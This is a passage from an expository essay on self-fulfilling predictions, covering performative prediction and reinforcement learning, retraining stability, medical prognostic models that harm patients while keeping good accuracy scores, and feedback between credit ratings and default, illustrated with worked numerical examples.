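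Bloise and colleagues also started from zero to select a utility, but zero is easier to justify here because the agent's aim is a sum, and a sum with no terms is 0. The true optimum is therefore grounded in a stronger sense than the bank forecasts, where someone had to supply the baseline separately.

Bertsekas and Yu show that in problems with chance and both positive and negative rewards, the true optimum need not solve the Bellman equation, so no rule for choosing among solutions can find it. In deterministic shortest-path problems where every cycle has a positive cost, value iteration is much faster when it starts from an overestimate of the costs, and programmers usually prefer such starts. If there is a zero-cost cycle, starting this way leads to the best proper policy, which may not be the true optimum.

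Bertsekas shows that in problems with infinitely many states and no negative costs, the true optimum has the smallest cost of any solution and the best proper policy has the largest, within a suitable class of functions. In deterministic problems, the number of other solutions between them can be zero, finite or infinite. Value iteration can end at either extreme, depending on where it starts.

### An option that the agent never tries again

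A learner can also hold a wrong estimate for the same reason as the lender who turned every applicant away. Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 0.5 or 3.5 with equal probability, for an average of 2. The agent tries the risky option once, gets 0.5 and takes that as its estimate. If the agent is *greedy*, meaning that it always picks the option with the highest current estimate, it then chooses the safe option forever, and its estimate of the risky one stays at 0.5.

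The agent has the wrong model of the risky option and solves that model correctly, so neither discounting nor choosing a better solution of the Bellman equation helps here.

Game theorists call the version with several players a *self-confirming equilibrium*. As Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play. They may be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because it believes that the existing seller would start a price war. If the seller would have shared the market, the belief is false, but the firm never finds out because it never enters. A Nash equilibrium is stricter, because it requires each player's strategy to be a best response to what the others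 would actually do, and this firm's strategy is not.

A greedy learner corrects its overestimates, because it chooses those options and sees their payoffs, but its underestimates persist because it avoids the options it underrates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. In their explanation, the habit of repeating successful actions is enough to produce both risk aversion and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to character or culture.

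The effect is large even in this small example. If many agents try the risky option and keep choosing it as long as its average payoff so far is at least 1, half of them draw 0.5 first and give up at once, and about 51 per cent give up eventually. (Relative to the safe payoff, each draw moves an agent's running total down by 0.5 or up by 2.5, five times as far, so the probability q of ever giving up satisfies q = ½ + ½q⁶.) In the long run, the agents' average estimate of the risky option is about 1.24, although the option is worth 2 and no draw was biased. None of these agents has any attitude to risk, though an observer might conclude that half of them dislike it.

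Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who sample an unpromising option less often without avoiding it completely. Suppose an agent takes ten more draws after a first draw of 3.5 but only two more after a first draw of 0.5. If the later draws average 2, the final estimates are 2.14 and 1.5, which average 1.82. The bad first draw has more influence on the final estimate because fewer draws follow it.

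### What exploration can correct

*Exploration* means trying an action that currently looks inferior in order to learn more about it. It works here as experimental loans would for the lender. If the agent takes the risky option once every twenty rounds, its estimate of that option approaches 2. At first, though, the agent expects each trial to yield 0.5 less than the alternative, so an agent that cares little about the future might reasonably refuse to explore.

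The agent that holds v = 10 is harder to correct. If it stops once as an experiment, it receives the 1 it expected. Its estimate of the value of waiting is wrong, but waiting never reveals the error. Exploration helps this agent only if it estimates the value of the policy it actually follows, including the experiments. Suppose it stops by chance in 5 per cent of rounds. The value of that policy satisfies v = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95v, whose only solution is 1, because the occasional stops make the policy proper. A learner that explores but still updates with the maximum over actions, as many do, stays at 10.

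An agent can't choose between self-fulfilling value estimates by exploring. Suppose a café decides each Sunday whether to open. Staying closed saves 1 in wages and heating. Opening brings in 2 if customers expect the café to be open and nothing otherwise, and they expect it to do what it usually does. If the café is usually closed, a trial opening brings in nothing, so the owner concludes that opening doesn't pay. If it is usually open, a trial closure saves 1 but loses 2, so the owner concludes that it should stay open. Both conclusions are correct under the café's usual policy, and each gives the owner a reason to keep that policy.

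As with the bank forecasts, the owner can test the alternative only by adopting it, here for long enough that customers notice. Even if the owner then finds that opening every Sunday earns 2, the old estimate wasn't false, because opening on a single Sunday was worth nothing at the time. The owner would have good reason to prefer the new policy because it earns more, not because its estimates are more accurate.

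### When the environment reacts to the policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies this kind of problem in general. Its examples are recommender systems that change how people use a platform and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. Let V(π′ | π) be the expected discounted reward from following policy π′ in the environment that results when the agent deploys policy π.

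A policy π is *performatively optimal* if no policy π′ has a V(π′ | π′) higher than V(π | π). It is *performatively stable* if no policy π′ has a V(π′ | π) higher than V(π | π), so the agent has no reason to change its policy once the environment has reacted to it. A stable policy corresponds to a prediction that is best for the data it produces.

A stable policy can differ from the best policy even with one state and two actions. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent plays action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. If ε is 0.2, the best policy plays a with probability ¼, which gives rewards of 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, and an average of 0.525. But because b now has the higher reward, an agent that retrains will switch to b entirely, and both rewards then become 0.5. Always playing b is the only stable policy, even though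 its average reward is lower.

The café has the opposite problem, with too many stable policies. If it opens on a share q of Sundays and attendance is proportional to q, opening brings in 2q and staying closed is worth 1. The stable policies are q = 0, q = 1 and q = ½, where the two actions are worth the same. Average earnings are 2q² + 1 − q, which is 1 at q = 0, 2 at q = 1 and 1 at q = ½. Repeated retraining leads to q = 0 from any starting point below ½ and to q = 1 from any above it.

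Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable solution always exists if the environment reacts smoothly to the agent's policy. They describe a policy by its *occupancies*, the discounted number of times that the agent expects to take each action in each state. The environment reacts smoothly if a change in the occupancies changes the rewards by at most εr times the size of that change, and the transition probabilities by at most εp times. The proof uses a theorem related to Brouwer's, so it doesn't limit the number of stable solutions.

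To make retraining converge, they subtract a penalty from the agent's objective, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies. The penalty discourages the agent from concentrating on a few actions. With S states, retraining converges to a single stable policy of the modified problem if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εr + 5Sεp) / (1 − γ)⁴

This condition can require a very large λ. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, εr = 0.01 and transitions that do not react, λ must exceed about 75,900. If there are four actions and rewards never exceed 1, the total reward is at most 10, but the penalty is at least about 94,000 for every policy, so the agent would do little except spread its actions evenly.

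In the café example, the penalty leaves only one stable policy, and it is a poor one. If each Sunday is a separate decision and customers are used to the café opening on a share q of Sundays, the best response to the penalised objective is to open on a share ½ + (q − ½)/λ, or the nearest possible share if that falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Any λ above 1 therefore shrinks the distance from ½ at every round, and the café ends up open on half of all Sundays. It then earns 1, which is half of what it could earn and no more than if it had stayed closed. Without the penalty, opening on half of all Sundays is the only stable policy that retraining moves away from.

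The stable policy is close to optimal when the environment reacts weakly. Mandal and colleagues bound the loss by a quantity that, for a suitable λ, falls to zero as εr and εp do. A similar argument covers stable policies without the penalty. Each does at least as well as the optimal policy would in the environment the stable policy creates, and that environment is nearly the same as the one the optimal policy creates. So the choice among stable policies matters most when the environment reacts strongly, which is also when the bound is least informative.

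The experiments use a grid on which one agent, the principal, steers a shared actor towards a goal. Other agents can override its moves for a penalty of 0.05. Ordinary squares carry a penalty of 0.01 and dangerous ones 0.5. The principal retrains repeatedly, and the others respond to its latest policy. A parameter β sets how sharply they respond. With λ at 1, retraining failed to settle when β was 200. With β at 10, it settled only if λ was large enough, and faster as λ rose. When the principal took one step towards a better policy each round instead of solving the whole problem, it settled if the steps were small and diverged if they were large. The plots mainly track how far the policy moves between rounds, so they don't show whether the principal settled on a good policy or would have reached another from a different start.

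The hot stove effect arises again when the agent has to learn the new environment from samples. The agent gets no data about actions that its deployed policy never takes, so Mandal and colleagues have to assume that this policy sometimes takes the actions that the best response would take. In their experiments, more samples brought the policy closer to the stable one.

Real environments also take time to react, as the café's customers would. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models an environment that depends on its own previous state as well as on the deployed policy, and examines a method that deploys the same policy several times before retraining. The method is still designed to find a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that all the earlier work looks for a stable policy,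 including extensions to contaminated data and to several competing agents. It looks for the performatively optimal policy instead.

That is a better target for the café, but the owner won't reach it by making small improvements to the policy. Opening on one Sunday in ten lowers average earnings from 1 to 0.92, and opening on one in four lowers them to 0.875. They don't rise above 1 until the café opens on more than half of Sundays. An owner who starts with the café closed on Sundays, and makes only small changes that raise earnings immediately, will keep it closed.

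## A predictive model retrained on the outcomes it causes

Mandal and colleagues took their two standards for a policy, stability and optimality, from earlier work on prediction. A typical predictive model takes a description x of a case, such as a loan application, and estimates an outcome y, such as default. Its estimates depend on a list of numbers θ, called its *parameters*. Training chooses the θ with the lowest average *loss* ℓ(z; θ), which measures the model's error on a case z = (x, y).

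Training normally assumes that the cases come from a fixed source. A lender breaks this assumption if it charges risky-looking applicants more interest, because the higher rate makes them more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, therefore replace the fixed source with a *distribution map* D, where D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using model θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the cases it causes:

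PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In these terms, a performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, and a performatively stable model θ\* has the lowest average loss on the fixed distribution D(θ\*). In *repeated retraining*, the owner fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Retraining is thus a reaction map from models to models, and the stable models are its fixed points. Perdomo and colleagues treat retraining as a search for an equilibrium, whereas engineers usually treat it as routine maintenance that keeps a model up to date with a changing world.

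Their first example is a coin flip, but the same formulas describe two groups of borrowers, marked X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. Here 2μ is how far apart the two groups' default rates would be if the model had no effect, and ε is the strength of that effect. With squared error as the loss, the two solutions are

stable: θ = μ/(1 − ε)  optimal: θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)

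When μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, the stable θ is 0.143, so the model predicts that 64.3 per cent of the riskier group will default, and 64.3 per cent do. With the optimal θ of 0.25, the model predicts 75 per cent, but only 67.5 per cent default. Its average loss is still lower, 0.225 against 0.230, because the exaggerated prediction pushes the groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. A lender who cared only about accuracy would prefer the optimal model, but the borrowers it pushed into default would presumably prefer the stable one.

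### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how strongly the data react. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they cause are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other by the cheapest route.
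- β, the *smoothness*, limits how quickly the slope of the loss in θ changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least curvature of the loss in θ. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor of the same name.)

Suppose two models are a distance d apart. The data they cause differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, this change moves the minimum by at most βεd/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ.

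If ε is less than γ/β, that factor is below 1, so by Banach's theorem there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. If the factor is 0.5 and the first model is a distance of 1 from the stable one, the theorem guarantees a distance of at most 0.001 after 10 rounds. If the factor is 0.9, the same guarantee takes 66 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is not met. The curvature condition is the least obvious. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let model θ cause the outcome y = εθ. The only stable model is θ = 0. But if retraining starts at θ = 0.2, y is positive, so the best response is −1. That makes y negative, so the best response becomes 1, and the models keep alternating between −1 and 1. This happens however small ε is, because when the loss has no curvature, a tiny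 change in the data can move the minimum from one end of the range to the other.

### A simulated lender

To test the theory, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that keeps retraining its model while applicants try to look creditworthy. They took 18,357 borrowers from a public credit dataset, chosen so that about 45 per cent had defaulted. The lender predicted default by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of an applicant's features into a probability. Applicants could change three of their ten features: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each applicant shifted these features by ε times the model's weights, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. A higher ε means that the features are easier to change.

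The lender added a penalty on large weights, which set γ to 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem covered at most the values of ε below 0.027, and only one of the values tested, 0.01, was low enough. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and never settled when ε was large. A second method, which takes one small step towards a better model before each release, also settled at small values of ε, although none of those values met the condition in its own theorem. The conditions are stricter than necessary, at least for this lender.

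The borrowers in this experiment are real, but a formula simulates their reactions. Under the formula, applicants change how they look on paper but default exactly as often as before, so it leaves out any effect of interest rates on default. The experiment therefore supports the claims about convergence, but it doesn't test a prediction that makes itself true. The published runs also don't compare different first models to see whether retraining leads to the same final model.

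### When retraining makes the model worse

In a smaller version of the simulation, with two features and a low ε, retraining ended close to the optimal model. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

That bound can be too loose to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available. Model θ causes the outcome z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Given z, the best model is βz/γ, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ. Substituting z = εθ into the loss gives

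PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to θ = 0. But if ε is also greater than γ/2β, the bracket is negative and θ = 0 has the highest performative risk of all. For example, let β and γ be 1, let ε be 0.75 and let θ range from −10 to 10. (Losses are negative here, and lower is better.)

| Model in use | Outcome it causes | Its loss | Retrained model | Loss the retrained model would have on the same data |
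|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | −16 | 6 | −18 |
| 6 | 4.5 | −9 | 4.5 | −10.1 |
| 4.5 | 3.375 | −5.1 | 3.375 | −5.7 |

In each round, the owner finds a model that would do better on the current data and releases it. The data then shift, and the new model does worse than the old one. The loss rises towards 0, although a model at 10 or −10 would have had a loss of −25. The bound on the distance from stable to optimal models is 15 here, but every model is within 10 of the stable one, so the bound doesn't rule out any of them.

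Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own opinions repeated and never learn how those opinions would fare elsewhere. They also show that the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/2β and a further condition holds on how the data respond to a blend of two models. An owner can then aim for the optimum directly and will reach it by making small improvements, because there is no lesser low point to get stuck in. The café owner in the last section could not do this, because earnings fell before they rose.

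The owner still has to measure how each change in the model affects the data. Miller and colleagues suggest first estimating the distribution map and then choosing the best model for that estimate. This takes much less data than searching by trial and error, but it requires a correct assumption about the map's general form. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that an owner can check that a model is stable by looking only at the data it causes. Checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would do on the data it would cause.

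### The first model decides

When ε is below γ/β, there is only one stable model, so the owner has nothing to choose. Above that level there may be several, and the first model can determine which one retraining reaches.

The bank-run map is a simple case. Suppose the model is a single forecast p and the loss is squared error. When runs occur with probability f(p), the best forecast is f(p), so retraining replaces p with f(p), as the newspaper's revisions do. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the theorem requires a sensitivity below 1. The sensitivity is the steepest slope of f, about 1.245.

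| Round | Start at 0.55 | Start at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| 15 | 0.104 | 0.887 |
| Limit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both owners follow the same procedure with the same public, and both end with a model that further retraining would leave alone.

The first model is usually trained on historical data. If those data predate any model, retraining starts from the baseline, and its result is grounded in the sense that every step follows from how things were before anyone made a forecast. But historical data often reflect an earlier model, or a rule of thumb that worked like one. Retraining then builds on a choice someone made long ago, perhaps without realising it.

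The original theory can't express this difference. As Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) note in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, D(θ) allows a comparison of two models but not of a model with none. They add the case in which nobody uses a model, and consider a predictor that estimates what would happen then. Under their assumptions, re-estimating this predictor from data collected after its release, with a correction for its effects, gives the same predictor back. Only one such predictor exists, because the baseline doesn't depend on the forecast. But it describes a world in which nobody uses it. If the baseline probability of a run is 0.3 and a newspaper prints that number, runs will happen less often than 0.3 implies.

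### How hard it is to find a stable model

Retraining can fail to find a stable model even when one exists, as the alternating example shows. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is *PPAD-hard* once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, which suggests that no efficient method would always succeed.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method. A standard example uses a vast network of separate one-way paths and loops. Given the start of one path, an end must exist, but following the path to it may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. Finding a Brouwer fixed point and finding a Nash equilibrium are both among the hardest problems in the class. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as these, so a fast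 method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

The hardness result holds even for very simple problems, in which the loss is squared distance and the data shift in proportion to the parameters. If the owner accepts an error of 0.001, by the paper's measure, the result applies with εβ/γ as low as about 1.07. With an error of 0.0001, it applies at about 1.007. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a fast method that works when εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a much smaller margin, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt. An owner could bring the ratio below 1 by adding a penalty that increases γ, but they warn that this may remove the stable models worth having, as the penalty on the café's policy did.

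These are worst-case results for models with many parameters. For a single forecast, bisection is fast. A newspaper could announce 0.5, see that runs occur less often than that, and search below 0.5, halving the range repeatedly until it reaches 0.1. If it had first announced 0.7, it would have seen runs more often than that, searched above 0.7 and found 0.9. The first announcement can therefore determine which forecast an efficient search finds, even if nobody intended it to. For large models, any rule that selects a stable model also has to find one, so the hardness results apply to every such rule.

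### Mixing models

An owner who is willing to randomise can avoid this difficulty. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) considers a *mixture*, which draws one model at random from a list for each prediction. People respond to the model that was drawn. A mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss on all the data that the mixture causes.

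Farina and Perdomo's theorem applies to online algorithms, which update a model after each new observation. The *regret* of such an algorithm is its total loss so far minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret per round shrinks to zero. If the loss has a suitable shape, many standard methods are no-regret, including gradient descent and retraining on all past data. They prove that after a no-regret algorithm runs for T rounds, an equal mixture of the T models it produced is stable, on average over the random data, to within the algorithm's regret divided by T.

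The proof does not restrict how people react to the model. No-regret algorithms keep their guarantee even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and a public that responds to the model is no worse than that opponent. This matters because real reactions often change abruptly with a small change in the prediction. In Wisconsin, public schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence that the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

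Recall the road that every driver avoids once the forecast probability of a jam reaches 0.5. No single forecast is correct, and retraining on the latest day alternates between 0 and 1. Suppose the forecaster instead starts at 0 and then always predicts the share of past days with a jam. The forecasts are

0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7, …

They approach ½, jams occur on about half of all days, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better than this sequence.

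But mixtures enlarge the problem of choosing. On the bank-run map, always announcing 0.1 is stable, as is always announcing 0.9 or using any mixture of the two. Each forecast in a mixture is the best one for the days on which it appears, so no single forecast can beat the mixture overall. The newspaper now has a continuous range of stable mixtures instead of three stable forecasts, and mixtures of 0.1 and 0.9 alone allow any average frequency of runs between those values.

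Some stable mixtures contain no correct forecast. Suppose the newspaper announces 0.2 or 0.8, each with probability ½. Runs follow with probability 0.158 in the first case and 0.821 in the second, so both forecasts are wrong. Their average squared error is 0.141. The best single forecast for the pooled data is about 0.49, and its error is higher, at 0.250, because it is the same on both kinds of day. The mixture therefore counts as stable, although the newspaper could improve it by correcting each forecast separately.

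The theorem also doesn't determine which mixture an algorithm will reach. If each round has one outcome and the newspaper bases each forecast on all past outcomes, its second forecast will be 1 if there was a run in the first round and 0 if there wasn't. Later forecasts drift towards 0.1 or 0.9, and luck in the early rounds largely decides which. Farina and Perdomo show that ordinary learning methods prevent a runaway cycle of corrections. They don't claim that the result is good, and it may not be good for the depositors.

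### A model that stays accurate and harms patients

Hospitals often judge a model that predicts survival by its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a higher chance of survival to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can have a good AUC after its release even though using it has made patients worse off.

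One example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has been treating all of these patients decides to spare some of them the side effects by treating only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a low chance of survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

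Some invented figures show what happens to the AUC. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and survival is as follows.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | All patients | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

Because of the model, one patient in ten dies who would have lived, yet its AUC rises by more than 0.1. This happens because the patients it harmed were those it had already ranked least likely to survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after release. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC.

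The AUC can also fall because a model is working. Suppose no patients receive a certain heart drug until a hospital starts giving it to those with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drug lowers their risk from 30 to 20 per cent, while the risk in an equally large low-risk group stays at 10 per cent, the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.60. If the hospital withdrew the model because of this fall, more patients would have heart attacks.

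So a change in the AUC is informative only to someone who knows what doctors did before. The results of van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups:

| Before the model | Who gets treatment now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
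| No one treated | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

Another common test is *calibration*, which compares predicted with actual frequencies. The radiotherapy model would fail this test at first, because it predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after its release has had no effect on outcomes. Either treatment didn't change, or it changed only for patients to whom it makes no difference. A hospital that requires calibration at both times would therefore reject any model that improves outcomes.

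Retraining would make things worse here. The model fitted to the new data predicts that 20 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive. The hospital still doesn't treat them, and 20 per cent survive. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable, so neither test detects the problem.

The same figures can produce two stable models. Suppose the hospital treats anyone whose predicted survival is above 30 per cent. If it used to treat everyone, the model learns that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so they continue to get treatment and 40 per cent continue to survive. If it used to treat no one, the model predicts 20 per cent survival for these patients, so they still get no treatment and 20 per cent survive. Each model is correct once the hospital uses it, and which one the hospital ends up with depends on its past practice.

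Accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing between the two models. The average squared error is 0.24 for the model that leads to treatment and 0.20 for the one that doesn't, because an outcome is easier to predict when it is nearly certain. Performative optimality therefore selects the model under which more patients die. The other model is clearly better because more patients survive, but neither stability nor accuracy measures survival.

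van Amsterdam and colleagues present the radiotherapy case as a hypothetical one, and they don't measure harm from a model in actual use. The practice it describes is real, however. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 per cent, and the model predicts a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. More of them die without ECMO, so the low prediction is self-fulfilling. The belief that ECMO wouldn't help them is self-confirming, because the hospital never gives them the treatment and so won't find out if the machines improve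 enough to save them.

Even a prediction that changes no outcome can prevent doctors from learning. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death is no evidence that they were right, and it looks the same in the records as a death caused by the withdrawal. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. That would help, although such patients may be few and unusual.

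A better approach, recommended by van Amsterdam and colleagues, is to use models that predict the outcome under each treatment. For a fast-growing tumour, such a model would predict 40 per cent survival with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without. Doctors can act on these figures without making either false, so the reaction map for each is flat and each has only one correct value. Doctors still have to decide whether the extra survival is worth the side effects, but they now do so openly. Learning both figures requires data on comparable patients, some who received the treatment and some who did not. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend testing any such model by giving it to a random selection of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

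This works because the model affects the patient through one identifiable decision. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest doing the same for loans by predicting default at each interest rate. A lender could then see how much of a borrower's risk comes from the rate, though applicants could still change their features to get a better score. A bank-run forecast has no such decision to condition on, because it affects each depositor mainly through what they expect the others to do.

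## A credit rating that sets the borrower's cost of debt

A credit rating affects a company largely through the interest rate on its debt. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade borrowers from AAA downwards by how likely they are to default. When the grade falls, lenders charge more, and the higher interest raises the chance of default, which is what the grade measures.

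Some loan contracts automatically adjust the interest rate when the borrower's credit rating changes. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) gives the example of a $2.25 billion credit line that Walt Disney took out in 2005. Disney would pay 0.13 percentage points above a benchmark rate if S&P rated it A+ or A, 0.14 points at A−, and 0.30 points at BBB− or below.

Agencies have found this circularity awkward. A few days after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, S&P explained why it typically ignored such clauses: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But two otherwise equal firms will default at different times if only one has such a clause, so giving them the same rating is inaccurate. The economist Gustavo Manso makes this point in a 2013 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, where he works out what accuracy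 requires when the rating affects the firm.

### The firm and the agency

In the working version, Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, describes a firm whose cash flow x changes at random:

dx = μ(x)dt + σ(x)dB

Here μ(x) is the expected rate of change, σ(x) sets the size of the random movements, and B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The firm pays interest C(R) when its rating is R, and a better rating never raises the interest. With a corporate tax rate of τ, the owners receive x − (1 − τ)C(R) until they default.

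When x is less than the interest, the owners have to put in their own money to avoid default. They do so as long as the prospect of recovery is worth the cost. Their best plan is to default the first time x falls to some threshold b.

The agency wants only to be accurate. Each grade stands for a range of default probabilities over a fixed period, and a rating is accurate if the firm's actual default probability lies in the range for its grade. Only cash flow varies, so a rating policy is a list H of the cash-flow levels at which the grade changes.

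Owners facing a policy H would default at some threshold b. The reaction map f takes H and returns the policy that would be accurate for that b, so an accurate policy is a fixed point of f.

### Why several policies can be accurate

Suppose the agency raises its thresholds, so that a firm needs more cash flow to get each grade. Some firms then pay more interest, and their owners default sooner. Default becomes more likely at every level of cash flow, so the accurate thresholds rise too. The map from the agency's thresholds to the accurate ones is therefore monotone, and by the Knaster–Tarski theorem it has a lowest and a highest fixed point. Manso calls these the soft-rating-agency equilibrium and the tough-rating-agency equilibrium, respectively. Owners wait longest to default under the soft policy, where ratings are high and interest is low, and default soonest under the tough one.

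Two different ratings of the same firm can each be right if issued, as a one-year example with invented figures shows. A high rating means a default probability below 20 per cent, and a low rating means 20 per cent or more. The firm's earnings are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and it defaults if they are less than the interest it owes. It owes 10 with a high rating and 30 with a low one, so its default probability is 10 per cent if rated high and 30 per cent if rated low.

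| Average earnings | Default probability if rated high | Default probability if rated low | Accurate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0% | 15% | high |
| 50 | 10% | 30% | either |
| 41 | 19% | 39% | either |
| 39 | 21% | 41% | low |
| 35 | 25% | 45% | low |

Manso's own numerical example has two grades, also divided at a default probability of 20 per cent. Cash flow tends to return to a long-run average of 1, and after-tax interest is 0.75 with the high grade and 1.3 with the low one, so a low-rated firm owes more in interest than it earns in an average year. Three rating policies are accurate. Bankruptcy destroys 20 per cent of the firm's value. The expected loss from bankruptcy, discounted to the present, is about 10 per cent of the firm's value under the harsh policy and close to zero under the lenient one.

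The result depends on how cash flow behaves. Manso also considers geometric Brownian motion, in which cash flow changes by random percentages and has no average to return to. The accurate rating thresholds are then fixed multiples of b, and the equilibrium condition becomes a linear equation in b with one solution. There is also only one accurate policy when interest doesn't depend on the rating. An analyst can check whether a particular firm has more than one by applying f repeatedly, starting once by assuming the firm always gets the top grade and once by assuming it always gets the bottom one. These runs lead to the lenient and harsh policies, and if the two are the same, there is only one accurate policy.

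### How a small shock causes a large downgrade

In the table, a fall in average earnings from 41 to 39 would raise the default probability only from 19 to 21 per cent if interest stayed at 10. But the high rating is no longer accurate at 21 per cent, so the agency has to give the low rating. Interest then rises to 30, and the default probability jumps to 41 per cent. A recovery in average earnings to 41 wouldn't restore the high rating, because the low rating remains accurate until average earnings exceed 60.

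In Manso's model too, a small unexpected shock, such as a rise in the general interest rate, can eliminate every accurate policy except the harsh one. A highly rated firm may then fall several grades at once, or default immediately if its cash flow is already below the harsh policy's default threshold.

S&P called this pattern the "credit-cliff dynamic". Manso shows that it can also start without a change in fundamentals if the lenient policy is dynamically unstable. The agency becomes slightly stricter, the owners respond by planning to default earlier, and the agency has to become stricter again, until it reaches the harsh policy. He concedes that the lenient policy is unstable only in a special case, where the two response curves just touch. If only one policy is accurate, repeated adjustment leads to it from any starting point, and ratings change gradually.

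### Adding the borrower's survival

Manso argues that, among accurate policies, the agency should choose the one under which the borrower is least likely to default, which is always the lenient policy. In the model, all of these policies produce equally informative ratings, and the only waste is the cost of bankruptcy. Welfare is only a tie-breaker here, and whether it is a legitimate standard in general is a separate question.

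Manso suggests that a small fee, which the borrower pays continuously until it defaults, would give the agency the right incentive. As the fee approaches zero, the agency puts accuracy first and considers the borrower's survival only when choosing among equally accurate ratings. This resembles the industry's usual arrangement, in which borrowers pay for their own ratings, though critics regard that as a source of bias.

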